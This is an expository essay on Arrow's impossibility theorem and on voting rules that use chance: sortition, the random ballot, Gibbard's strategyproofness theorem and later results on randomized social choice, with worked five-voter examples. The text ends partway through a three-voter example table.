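# Choosing by Lot: Sortition, Random Ballots and Arrow's Impossibility Theorem

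## Arrow's theorem and three ways to bring chance into a collective decision

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a central result of social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved it as a graduate student and received the Nobel Prize in economics in 1972. When a group ranks three or more options, no fixed rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while also meeting a few conditions that each seem modest on their own.

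Sortition is the choice of decision makers by lot instead of by election. Athens chose officials this way, and modern citizens' assemblies draw their members by lottery from among residents. In a related method, everyone votes and an official draws one ballot, which decides the outcome. People often recommend such methods as a way around Arrow's theorem, arguing that Arrow ruled out fixed rules and a draw is not a fixed rule. This argument has some merit, but how much depends on what the lot picks. Explaining why requires the theorem and the point in its proof where certainty matters.

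### Five voters and a majority cycle

An alternative is an option before a group, such as a candidate, a budget or a policy. Arrow assumed that each voter can rank all the alternatives from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and that these rankings are transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A profile is the full list of the voters' rankings. It does not show how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another. Arrow left this out because he saw no meaningful way to compare how strongly different people feel.

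A social welfare function is a rule that assigns one group ranking to every possible profile. A group adopts its rule before it knows what its members will want, so the rule has to cover every combination of their rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), three alternatives allow 13 different rankings once ties are included, so three voters can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles. Five voters can produce 371,293. The function can be pictured as a table with one row for each profile and a single group ranking at the end of each row.

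Here is one such profile, with five voters and three alternatives. Brandt (2017) works through it in *Rolling the Dice*, a survey of voting rules that use lotteries.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | a | b |

Suppose the group compares the alternatives two at a time and lets the majority decide. Of the five voters, three prefer a to b, four prefer b to c, and three prefer c to a. No ranking fits all three results. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each voter's own ranking is consistent, so the inconsistency comes from combining them. The example has no Condorcet winner, meaning an alternative that beats every other one head to head. Whichever alternative the group adopts, a majority would prefer another and, as Brandt stresses, its members all agree on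 which one.

In practice, the order of voting can decide the result. A committee that puts a against b first will keep a, then drop it for c. If it starts with b against c, it keeps b, then drops it for a. If it starts with c against a, it ends with b. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore choose the result. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article that set out the theorem, Arrow pointed out that deliberative bodies do take proposals in successive pairs. His example was federal aid to education, where recent Congresses had faced three alternatives: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

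Cycles are possible, but they appear to be uncommon in real elections. The mathematician Mossel (2021), in *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, considers a very large electorate in which each voter picks one of the six strict rankings of three alternatives at random. The probability of a cycle is then about 8.8 per cent. Real voters do not pick at random, and the philosopher List, in *Social Choice Theory*, notes that even small systematic departures from this model can make cycles considerably rarer. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, describe a database of about 3,000 elections with ranked ballots from the United States, Scotland and Australia. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round, and Condorcet methods, which look for the head-to-head winner, choose the same candidate in more than 99 per cent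 of them. This would be surprising if cycles among the leading candidates were frequent. Arrow's theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee across all profiles, so a rule that fails one of its conditions may still behave well in most elections.

### What Arrow proved

Condorcet had studied one rule. Arrow listed properties that any decent rule might have and asked which rules have them all. In its modern form the theorem runs as follows. Suppose there are at least two voters and at least three alternatives. Then no social welfare function meets all five of these conditions:

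1. Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking of the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. The Pareto condition: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every voter has the same preference between x and y in one profile as in another, the group ranks x and y the same way in both.
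5. No dictator: there is no voter such that, in every profile and for every pair x and y, the group ranks x above y whenever that voter strictly prefers x to y.

Other sources count the conditions differently. Flanigan and Volić list only the last three, because they build the first two into the definition of a social welfare function. Arrow derived the Pareto condition in a few lines instead of assuming it. He started from IIA and two other assumptions, that moving up in a voter's ranking never moves an alternative down in the group's ranking, and that no group preference holds regardless of what the voters think.

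Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Most familiar rules that do produce a ranking, such as the Borda count, violate IIA instead. With three alternatives, the Borda count awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. In the example b gets 6 points, a 5 and c 4, so the group ranks b above a. If the two voters in the top row switch to ranking a, c, b, then b falls to 4 points, a stays at 5 and c rises to 6. The group now ranks a above b, even though no voter has changed their ranking of those two.

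Critics have attacked IIA more than any of Arrow's other conditions, and his own defence of it was fairly weak. He imagined that a candidate dies after the polls close, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people had ranked the dead candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in this example the voters' preferences stay the same and the list of available candidates shrinks, whereas IIA compares two different sets of preferences over the same list. The political theorist Gerry Mackie also objects to the word "irrelevant". In the American presidential election of 2000, IIA would bar a rule from using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when it ranks Al Gore against George W. Bush, though Nader was on the ballot. A stronger defence is that IIA rules out a kind of strategic voting possible under rules like the Borda count, where a voter can help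 a favourite candidate by moving the main rival to the bottom of the ballot.

The last condition rules out only a dictator in Arrow's sense, who must be the same person in every profile. A voter who happens to be on the winning side of every question in one profile is not a dictator. This distinction matters for methods that use chance, because a voter picked by lot on the day does not prevail by rule in every case.

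A group that insists on a fixed rule has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting gives up the guarantee of a transitive ranking, and the Borda count gives up IIA. Limiting the profiles that can arise, for instance to single-peaked preferences along a left–right line, gives up the unrestricted domain. Slightly relaxing the demand for a transitive ranking helps surprisingly little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if the group's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, every rule that meets the remaining conditions is an oligarchy, in which a fixed set of voters decides when its members agree and each member can block a strict preference of the group.

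The political scientist William Riker read Arrow's theorem as a proof that government by the will of the people is incoherent. The economist Amartya Sen drew the milder conclusion that rankings alone contain too little information for good social choices.

### How the proof arrives at a dictator

The usual proof is based on which coalitions can determine the group's ranking. A coalition is decisive for x over y if the group ranks x above y whenever all the coalition's members prefer x to y, whatever everybody else thinks. By the Pareto condition, the whole electorate is decisive for every pair. The proof then shows that this coalition can be reduced to one person who is still decisive for every pair.

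The proof first shows that a coalition with power over one pair of alternatives has power over every pair. Suppose a coalition gets its way on a over b even when everyone outside it prefers b to a. Consider a profile in which the members rank a above b above c, while the outsiders put b on top and order a and c as they like. The group ranks a above b because the coalition does, and b above c by the Pareto condition, since everyone prefers b to c. By transitivity, the group ranks a above c. This holds however the outsiders order a and c, and by IIA the group's ranking of that pair depends only on how individuals rank those two alternatives. The coalition is therefore decisive for a over c as well. Repeating the argument with the alternatives in other positions extends its power to every pair.

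The next step is to show that any decisive coalition with two or more members contains a smaller decisive coalition. The proof in the lecture notes of Starr and Moon (2010) uses a cyclic profile, such as that of the five voters above. Suppose that the four voters in the top two rows of the table form a decisive coalition, and divide it into the pair that ranks a, b, c and the pair that ranks b, c, a. All four prefer b to c, so the group ranks b above c. The rest of the argument depends on how the group ranks a and c.

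If the collective ranking puts a above c, the two voters who rank the options a-b-c have prevailed over the other three, who all prefer c to a. By the spreading argument, those two voters are decisive over every pair of options.

If the collective ranking does not place a above c, it places c level with a or higher. Since it places b above c, it must also place b above a, by transitivity. Only the two voters who rank the options b, c, a prefer b to a, and the other three disagree. Those two voters have therefore prevailed on their own, so they are decisive over every pair of options.

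In both cases, the argument has narrowed a coalition of four to a coalition of two. Applying it again gives one of those two voters full power. The same reasoning works for any number of voters, however the coalition is divided, and it stops only when a single voter is left, who is a dictator.

The crucial step depends on how the group ranks a and c. That ranking is definite only because a social welfare function assigns a single, certain ranking to each profile. Suppose instead that the procedure includes a draw that puts a above c with probability 2/5 and c above a with probability 3/5. Then neither branch of the argument holds with certainty, and the coalition's power does not pass in full to either pair. Any claim that chance escapes Arrow's theorem must rely on the proof failing at this step. But one can rewrite Arrow's conditions to apply to probabilities, and it takes further theorems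 to determine whether an impossibility then returns.

### Voters who misreport

So far we have assumed that voters report their rankings sincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Gibbard published in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, covers rules that take everyone's rankings and return one winner. If at least three alternatives can win and no voter is a dictator, such a rule is not strategyproof, meaning that in some profile, some voter can get a winner they prefer by reporting a false ranking.

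Plurality voting, which elects the alternative with the most first places, illustrates it. In the example, a and b have two first places each and c has one. If the rule breaks ties in favour of b, then b wins, which is the worst outcome for the fifth voter, whose favourite is c. That voter cannot get c elected, but can elect a, with three first places, by falsely ranking it first.

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem are closely related, and both assume that the votes fully determine the outcome, which is a ranking in Arrow's theorem and a single winner in Gibbard and Satterthwaite's. As stated, neither theorem covers a procedure that returns probabilities.

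### Where the lot can enter

Ordinary voting already involves chance when there is a tie. Brandt gives the smallest case, in which two voters each vote for a different one of two alternatives. A fixed rule that names a single winner must favour one of the voters or one of the alternatives, so the tie is usually broken by lot. Most rules called deterministic are deterministic only when there is no tie. In the earlier example, if the fifth voter had voted sincerely and the rule had not favoured b, plurality voting would have had to choose between a and b by lot.

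More ambitious proposals give chance a regular role, and they differ in what is drawn. In one, all citizens vote and a single ballot, drawn at random, determines the result. The legal scholar Amar (1984), in *Choosing Representatives by Lottery Voting*, proposed this as a thought experiment for electing legislators in local districts. The philosopher Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, also called it lottery voting and used it to argue that political equality and majority rule are separate ideas. It is also known as random ballot or, among economists, random dictatorship. With the five voters above, it selects a with probability 2/5, b with 2/5 and c with 1/5.

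Chance may instead pick the outcome. The rule uses all the ballots to compute a lottery, which assigns a probability to each alternative, and then draws the winner according to those probabilities. Many such rules exist, and they can give different lotteries for the same ballots. One rule could set the probabilities in proportion to the Borda points, which in the example gives b 6/15, a 5/15 and c 4/15. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in the expected number of voters who prefer its result. In the example, it gives a 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. Before the draw, a random ballot also amounts to a lottery over alternatives, so Brandt treats it within the same mathematical framework. But a random ballot uses only each voter's first choice, while the Borda points and the maximal lottery also depend on how voters rank the remaining alternatives.

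In sortition, the organisers draw a panel at random from the population before anyone has voted, and people who are not drawn have no vote in the panel's decision. The panel typically hears evidence, discusses it and then decides. The mathematics of sortition concerns each person's chance of a seat and how well the members reflect the public, so Flanigan and Volić discuss it under deliberative democracy, apart from voting theory. The random draw is over before the panel meets, and the members, who have their own profile of preferences, still need a rule for reaching a decision.

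Real proposals can combine these elements. Under Amar's scheme, a ballot drawn at random fills each district's seat, but the legislature still needs a separate rule for passing laws.

Claims that random selection is "immune to Arrow" often confuse these methods, which are easy to mix up because each involves a lot and is called a lottery. Brandt moves within two sentences from lotteries over outcomes to the Athenian practice of choosing officials by lot. This is harmless as historical background in a survey that makes no claim about citizens' assemblies. A randomly drawn ballot involves no dictator chosen in advance, but it does not follow that a citizens' assembly escapes the theorem. Five panel members with the rankings in the table above will have a majority for a over b, for b over c, and for c over a, however they were selected.

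## Random ballot: letting one drawn voter decide

Under a random ballot, an official draws one voter's ballot from a drum. The group adopts the first choice on that ballot if it needs only a winner, or the whole list if it needs a full ranking. With the five voters of the running example, the group's ranking is a, b, c with probability 2/5, b, c, a with probability 2/5, and c, a, b with probability 1/5.

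### Arrow's conditions, one at a time

The rule covers every profile, since any ballot can be drawn. It also always yields a transitive ranking, because it adopts one person's whole ranking and Arrow assumed that each person's ranking is transitive. Pairwise majority voting produced a cycle from these five ballots because a different majority won each of the three comparisons.

To test the Pareto condition, we need two alternatives that everybody ranks in the same order. The example has none, so we add a fourth alternative, d, which all five voters place directly below b. Since b is above d on every ballot the official could draw, the group never ranks d above b, and d cannot win.

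Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) has to be restated in terms of probabilities, because the group's ranking of a and b now varies from draw to draw. The natural version is that the probability of ranking a above b depends only on how the voters rank those two. Three of the five voters prefer a to b, so the probability is 3/5. Now let the two voters in the top row of the table switch from a, b, c to a, c, b, the change that reversed the Borda count's ranking of a and b. The probability is still 3/5, because moving c does not change how those voters rank a and b. The same holds for every pair. Even when the majorities run in a circle, as they do here, there is always a lottery over transitive rankings that matches the voters' shares on all pairs at once, since the random ballot is such a lottery, as MacIver (2011) points out in *Maximum entropy methods for single-winner elections?*.

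This version of IIA applies to rankings, not to the chance of winning. If the fifth voter switches from c, a, b to a, c, b, nobody has changed their mind about a and b, yet a's chance of winning rises from 2/5 to 3/5 while b's stays at 2/5. Sewell (2025) remarks in *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* that the random ballot meets all of Arrow's conditions, while noting that Arrow's rules return rankings and the random ballot, as usually defined, returns probabilities of winning. The remark is right for the version that adopts the whole drawn ranking, but it needs qualifying for the version that only picks a winner.

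The remaining condition is that no voter is a dictator. Each of the five voters has a 1/5 chance of supplying the ranking, so none is certain to supply it.

### Where the escape lies

Suppose the official draws the fifth voter's ballot. The group then follows the rule "adopt the fifth voter's ranking", which is a dictatorship in Arrow's sense. This rule meets four of Arrow's conditions and fails only the fifth, non-dictatorship. The random ballot is thus a lottery over five dictatorships. It is transitive, respects unanimity and satisfies independence because each of them does, and the draw gives every voter a chance to decide. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the theorem is about social welfare functions, which assign one ranking to each profile, and here the same profile can lead to three different rankings.

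Arrow's proof starts with a coalition that always gets its way and narrows it until one member has all the power. Under the random ballot, however, a coalition gets its way with a probability equal to its share of the voters, so splitting the coalition also splits its power. The four voters in the top two rows of the table can guarantee a probability of 4/5 that b ranks above c. If we divide them into two pairs, each pair can guarantee only 2/5, and each voter alone can guarantee only 1/5.

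Once the draw is over (ex post), one person's ballot has settled everything and the other four have had no effect, so an obvious complaint is that the random ballot has a dictator after all. The defence is that Arrow's condition excludes only a dictator fixed in advance, and before the draw (ex ante) nobody is in that position. As Amar (1995) writes in *Lottery Voting*, "each ballot has an equal chance of casting the winning vote". The drawn voter also filled in the ballot without knowing that it would count, and so could not bargain with the power or sell it.

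The formal literature takes the ex ante view. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) defines a dictator of a random rule as a voter for whom the rule gives y no chance whenever that voter prefers x to y. No voter in the example is a dictator. The fifth voter, for instance, prefers c to a, but a still wins with probability 2/5.

This definition is easy to satisfy, however. A rule that drew one particular voter's ballot 99 times in 100 would have no dictator either. The random ballot is fair because it has a stronger property called anonymity, which requires that the probabilities stay the same when voters swap ballots. Anonymity rules out unequal chances, but someone could still object to letting one person settle a grave matter alone, however that person was chosen. Meeting Arrow's condition does not answer this objection, because the condition was not designed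 to rule out such decisions.

### Why a drawn voter has no reason to lie

When a rule returns probabilities, we have to define what it means for a voter to gain by lying. Gibbard assumed that each voter assigns every alternative a number, its utility, and judges a lottery by its expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by the probabilities. The ballots show only rankings, so the utilities are unknown. He therefore called a random rule strategyproof only if an honest ballot gives at least as much expected utility as any other, for every set of utilities that fits the voter's true ranking. Equivalently, for each alternative x, an honest ballot must give the voter at least as good a chance of getting x or something better as any other ballot would.

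The fifth voter, whose true ranking is c, a, b, gained by falsely putting a first under plurality voting with ties broken in favour of b. Under the random ballot, the same lie changes the chances of a, b and c from 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 to 3/5, 2/5 and 0. This only moves a fifth of the probability from the voter's favourite to the second choice, which is a loss whatever the utilities are. A ballot has no influence unless the official draws it, and then it alone decides the outcome, so a voter never has a reason to put anything but the true favourite at the top.

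### Gibbard's theorem

Gibbard wanted to know which other random rules are strategyproof when voters submit strict rankings, without ties. He gave three examples:

- Draw a ballot and choose its first alternative. This is the random ballot.
- Draw two alternatives and let the majority decide between them. In the five-voter example each pair comes up with probability 1/3, and each alternative wins exactly one of the pairs, so each has a 1/3 chance.
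- Toss a coin to decide which of these two methods to use.

He called all three unattractive, then proved that every strategyproof rule is much like them. Every such rule is a lottery over unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one voter's ballot. A duple rule allows only two alternatives to win, whatever the voters want.

The lottery in proportion to Borda points also fits this pattern, though not obviously. Brandt lists it among the strategyproof rules. We get the same probabilities by drawing two alternatives at random, then drawing one voter, and choosing whichever of the two that voter prefers. Each pair is drawn with probability 1/3, and 2/5 of the voters prefer b to a while 4/5 prefer b to c. So b wins with probability 1/3 × 2/5 + 1/3 × 4/5 = 6/15, which is its share of the Borda points.

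The proof begins with two requirements for when a voter swaps two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot. The swap must not change any other alternative's chance of winning, and it must never lower the chance of the alternative that moves up. Without the first requirement, a voter could raise the combined chance of their top two alternatives by reordering the ballot while keeping the same two on top. A voter who valued those two almost equally, and everything else at next to nothing, would then have a reason to lie. Gibbard showed that the two requirements together are equivalent to strategyproofness. He then showed that the effect of swapping x and y is the sum of a part that depends only on the voter's own ballot, which unilateral rules account for, and a part that depends only on how all the voters rank x against y, which duple rules account for.

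A corollary, which Gibbard credits to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein, adds the ex post Pareto condition, that x has no chance of winning if everyone prefers z to x. With at least three alternatives, this eliminates the duple rules, because a rule that can only choose x or y must choose one of them even when everyone prefers z to both. It also makes the one voter whose ballot determines the outcome of a unilateral rule a dictator. If that voter prefers x to y, the rule cannot give y any chance when all the others agree, and since the rule depends only on that voter's ballot, it cannot give y any chance when they disagree either. The only remaining rules are lotteries over dictators, and if the rule must also treat voters equally, only the random ballot remains.

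Gibbard regarded this result as bad news. He called mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide, and concluded that a group can rule out manipulation only by making an exorbitant sacrifice. Brandt considers the result much more positive than the theorem about fixed rules, because a random ballot treats everyone alike, unlike a fixed dictator, which is plainly unfair. Both accept the mathematics, but they disagree about how bad it is to let one ballot decide.

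An undisputed drawback of the random ballot is that it can give every voter a lower expected utility than another option would. Suppose one voter has utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for x, y and z, and another has 0, 0.9 and 1. The random ballot picks x or z with equal probability, so each voter's expected utility is 0.5. Choosing y for certain would give both of them 0.9, but the random ballot never selects y because it is nobody's first choice. Gibbard proved that with three or more alternatives, a strategyproof rule must have a fixed dictator if it never selects one lottery when everyone would prefer another, given their actual utilities.

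Richer ballots, such as ones on which voters state how strongly they feel, mostly do not help. In *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, Gibbard (1978) considered any procedure with finitely many options for each voter in which every voter has a best option regardless of what the others do. He showed that when voters use their best options, the procedure again amounts to a lottery over unilateral and duple rules.

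### Voters who are indifferent

So far every voter has had a single favourite. If the drawn voter has two, a and b, the official could toss a coin, but this might select b when everyone else prefers a. The usual remedy is random serial dictatorship. The official puts all the voters in random order. The first voter keeps all their favourites and strikes out the rest, the second keeps their favourites among those left, and so on. If several alternatives remain at the end, every voter is indifferent among them, and the official picks one by lot. The procedure is simple to run, but Brandt notes that calculating the odds in advance is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest counting problems, with no known efficient method.

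Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof, and it never selects an alternative if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. It can still waste probability. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, give an example with four voters and four alternatives:

| Voter | Best | Next | Next | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
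| 1 | a and c, tied | b | d | |
| 2 | b and d, tied | a | c | |
| 3 | a | d | b | c |
| 4 | b | c | a | d |

If voter 3 comes first, a wins, and if voter 4 comes first, b wins. If voter 1 comes first, a and c remain, and c wins only if voter 4 is next. If voter 2 comes first, b and d remain, and d wins only if voter 3 is next. Over all 24 orders, a and b each win with probability 5/12, and c and d each with probability 1/12. An even lottery between a and b would be better for all four voters, whatever utilities fit their rankings. Voter 1, for example, would still get a tied favourite half the time, but would otherwise always get b, instead of sometimes getting d.

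Brandl and colleagues proved that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no extension of the random ballot can avoid this waste while treating voters equally, treating alternatives equally and being strategyproof even in a weak sense. Their proof works through a chain of thirteen profiles, ending with a voter whose true ranking is b, c, a, d. If this voter votes honestly, b wins with probability 1/2, and a and c each win with probability 1/4. If the voter pretends to be indifferent between b and c, the conditions force an even lottery between those two, which moves the 1/4 chance from the voter's third choice, a, to the second choice, c.

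Later work showed that no rule has all four properties, so the problem extends beyond the random ballot. The first proof was computer-generated, ran to 14 pages and used 47 preference profiles. Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, replaced it with a proof of less than two pages. Random serial dictatorship is consistent with this result only because it meets a weaker standard of efficiency, which excludes inferior alternatives but permits inferior lotteries.

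### Asking for less honesty, or for less from the rule

A rule fails Gibbard's strict definition of strategyproofness if lying would benefit a voter under even one set of utilities, however far-fetched. Brandt and Lederer study a weaker version, in which a lie counts as successful only if it raises the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits their ranking.

A rule that draws the winner with chances proportional to the square of the number of first places illustrates the difference. If a, b and c have 2, 2 and 1 first places, the squares are 4, 4 and 1, and the chances are 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. If the fifth voter, who ranks c first and b last, falsely puts a first, then a has three first places and b two, and the chances become 9/13, 4/13 and 0. This makes b less likely but rules out c, so a voter who likes a nearly as much as c gains, while one who cares only about c loses.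 The rule is therefore weakly strategyproof but not strategyproof. With higher powers, it comes as close to ordinary plurality voting as one likes.

Weak strategyproofness also permits rules that always choose the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other head-to-head, when there is one. One such rule, the Condorcet rule, otherwise gives all the alternatives equal chances, including any that everybody considers worse than another. Brandt and Lederer conjecture that no weakly strategyproof rule can both always choose the Condorcet winner and exclude alternatives that everybody considers worse than another. They proved this for rules that give an equal chance to every alternative they might choose, provided there are at least five alternatives and an odd number of at least five voters. If voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no weakly strategyproof rule always chooses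 the Condorcet winner.

The opposite approach is to keep Gibbard's strict standard and find the highest probability of winning that a rule can guarantee a Condorcet winner. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, found that with m alternatives and at least three voters, no strategyproof rule can guarantee more than 2/m. Gibbard's method of drawing two alternatives and holding a majority vote reaches this limit, because a Condorcet winner wins whenever it is one of the two. The limit is 2/3 with three alternatives and 1/5 with ten. The random ballot offers no general guarantee, since with four or more alternatives a Condorcet winner may be everyone's second choice and so have no chance of winning.

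An example with three voters shows why a rule can't guarantee that a Condorcet winner is chosen without sometimes rewarding a lie. The voters have the rankings a, c, b; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Here c is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must choose it for certain. If the first voter reports a, b, c instead, the majorities form a cycle, and the rule must give some alternative a chance. Suppose that alternative is a; the example is symmetrical enough that the same argument works for b or c. If the first voter cares a great deal about a and little about the difference between b and c, she gains by lying because a now has a chance of being chosen.

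The table compares these rules for five voters with strict rankings over three alternatives. The first three columns of figures give the chances of a, b and c in the running example. With so few voters and alternatives, a Condorcet winner is always at least one voter's first choice.

| Rule | a | b | c | Strategyproof | Excludes alternatives worse for everyone | Least chance for a Condorcet winner |
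|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | yes | yes | 1/5 |
| Two drawn alternatives, then a majority vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | yes | no | 2/3 |
| In proportion to Borda points | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/15 | yes | no | 2/5 |
| In proportion to squared first places | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | weakly | yes | 1/9 |
| Condorcet rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | weakly | no | 1 |

Tolerating a small chance of a bad outcome doesn't help much either. Brandt and colleagues showed that if a strategyproof rule keeps the chance of choosing any alternative that is worse for everyone than some other well below 1/m, it must use a random ballot much of the time, though voters may have unequal chances of being drawn. With a limit of 1/(2m), for instance, the rule must use a random ballot at least half the time.

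In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) requires only that voters with certain kinds of utilities cannot gain by lying. One of his rules elects an alternative for certain if all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise uses the random ballot. Suppose k is 1 and there are five voters. Three rank a first, one ranks c first, and the last has the ranking b, a, c. If the last voter is honest, a wins with probability 3/5, and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If this voter falsely ranks a first, a is certain to win. For a voter who values b, a and c at 10, 4 and 0, honesty is better, with an expected value of 4.4 against 4 for the lie. If the values are 10, 8 and 0, the lie is better, with a value of 8 against 6.8 for honesty.

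In general, Lederer's rule gives voters no reason to lie if their first choice is better than their second by at least k times the gap between their second choice and their last. This is an improvement for electorates with strong favourites, because a near-unanimous choice no longer depends on luck. It does not extend to Condorcet winners. Lederer shows that with four or more alternatives, a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one gives some voters a reason to lie, even if we consider only one set of utilities for each ranking, as long as these sets follow the same pattern.

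The newest extension covers procedures that draw a shortlist, from which someone later picks the winner. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility*, require such a procedure to be strategyproof and to adopt any shortlist that all voters consider best. If voters may differ about which shortlisted alternatives are likely to win, only a random ballot qualifies, though again voters may have unequal chances of being drawn. If all voters expect each shortlisted alternative to have an equal chance, the group can also draw two voters and shortlist both their favourites. Other rules are possible only with exactly three alternatives and at least four voters.

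### A random ballot without a random draw

Sewell reports that most voters he has met strongly dislike the random ballot. Some object that minorities might win, an objection he thinks is unreasonable. Others object that they cannot check the draw, which he considers fair. An official who disliked the result could quietly draw again. His proposal is meant to address this with a calculation that anyone can repeat.

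Along with a ranking, each voter submits a secret six-digit number. The organiser adds up the numbers and enters the last six digits of the sum into a published pseudo-random number generator, a program that always produces the same random-looking sequence from the same starting number. The output selects a voter, and that voter's first choice wins. To fill more seats, the organiser deletes the winner from all the ballots and continues with the next voter the program selects. Anyone who has the ballots and the numbers can run the program and confirm the result.

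The method is deterministic in the sense that the same submissions always produce the same winner. Sewell says it is not a counterexample to Arrow's or Gibbard's theorem, because those theorems are about rules that use only the rankings, and his method also uses the numbers. If the numbers are fixed and all different, the program picks the same voter whatever the rankings are, and that voter is a dictator in Arrow's sense. The method avoids having a dictator only because nobody knows all the numbers while voting.

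Its resistance to manipulation also depends on secrecy. A voter gains no advantage by choosing a particular number if at least one other voter has chosen a number at random and kept it secret, because every possible total is then equally likely. If all the others reveal their numbers, the last voter can try numbers in the published program until it picks their own ballot. Sewell therefore assumes that at least two voters keep their numbers secret, and argues that anyone who reveals a number risks letting somebody else decide the election.

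Equal treatment is only approximate, because a million possible starting numbers rarely divide evenly among the possible results. The organiser uses the same technique to order the names on the ballot paper. Seven candidates can appear in 5,040 orders, and a million is not divisible by 5,040. Sewell measured an average error of about 0.25 per cent in the probabilities of those orders. Exact equality holds only in the limit of ever longer numbers and with a perfect generator. Still, six-digit numbers came very close to a true random ballot in a trial with 100 voters and five candidates. The proposal lets voters verify the draw but does not change minorities' chances of winning.

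## What Arrow's theorem becomes when the social choice may be random

The random ballot meets Arrow's conditions once we restate them in terms of probabilities. Arrow asked which rules meet his conditions, and found only dictatorships. Economists have asked the same question about random rules since 1978, and their theorems rule out almost all rules except the random ballot and its relatives. How many they rule out depends on how we define consistency among a group's random choices.

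When a group does not use chance, Arrow's standard of consistency is clear. The group must have one transitive ranking and choose the best available alternative in that ranking. When the group may use chance, there are several possible standards. The most direct is that the group draws a transitive ranking from a lottery.

### The power of a coalition

*Preference aggregation with randomized social orderings* (Barberà and Sonnenschein, 1978) studies lotteries of this kind, in which the odds of each group ranking depend on the ballots. It requires every ranking that might be drawn to satisfy the Pareto condition. It also requires independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) for pairs, in the same probabilistic form that the random ballot meets. For simplicity, assume that neither the voters' rankings nor the group's contain ties.

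Under these conditions every coalition has a fixed amount of power, defined as the probability that the group ranks x above y when the coalition's members prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. This probability is the same for every pair, by an argument much like Arrow's. When everyone prefers b to c, any ranking the group draws with a above b also has a above c, so the coalition has at least as much power over a against c as over a against b. Such comparisons can be chained through all the pairs and back to the first, so the coalition's power must be equal over all of them.

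Any ranking of a, b and c makes one or two of these three statements true: a is above b, b is above c, and c is above a. In a lottery over rankings, the probabilities of the three statements therefore sum to between 1 and 2. Sprumont (2025), in *Randomized collective choices based on a fractional tournament*, uses this triangle condition to describe which vote shares can arise from voters with transitive rankings. In the example with five voters, the shares are 3/5, 4/5 and 3/5, which sum to exactly 2. Three majorities of 70 per cent cannot form a cycle, because their shares would sum to 2.1.

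We now divide a coalition into two parts, S and T. The members of S rank x, z, y, the members of T rank y, x, z, and everybody else ranks z, y, x. Only S prefers x to y, only T prefers y to z, and only S and T prefer x to z. If the group draws a ranking with x above z, it must also have x above y or y above z, since otherwise z would be above y and y above x, and so z above x. The power of the whole coalition is therefore at most the power of S plus the power of T. Economists call this property subadditivity.

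Arrow's theorem is the case in which every coalition has a power of either 0 or 1. If a coalition with power 1 splits in two, subadditivity requires at least one part to have power 1, and repeatedly splitting such a part ends with a dictator. This argument no longer works when powers can lie between 0 and 1.

Subadditivity is a weak restriction, though. A group could respect unanimity and rank each disputed pair either way with probability 1/2, however many voters are on each side. In a group of five, one dissenter would then have as much power as the other four voters together. This rule meets both of Barberà and Sonnenschein's conditions as long as a lottery over transitive rankings with these odds exists. The odds satisfy the triangle condition for any three alternatives, and Sprumont reports that Dridi proved in 1980 that this is enough for such a lottery to exist with up to five alternatives.

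### Why a sixth alternative matters

Rules like this are impossible when there are at least six alternatives. McLennan (1980) proved in *Randomized preference aggregation* that power is then additive. This means that each voter has a fixed weight, the weights sum to 1, and the probability that the group ranks x above y is the total weight of the voters who prefer x to y.

An example with three voters shows what goes wrong with the even odds.

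| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | y2, y3, x1, y1, x2, x3 |
| 2 | y1, y3, x2, y2, x1, x3 |
| 3 | y1, y2, x3, y3, x1, x2 |

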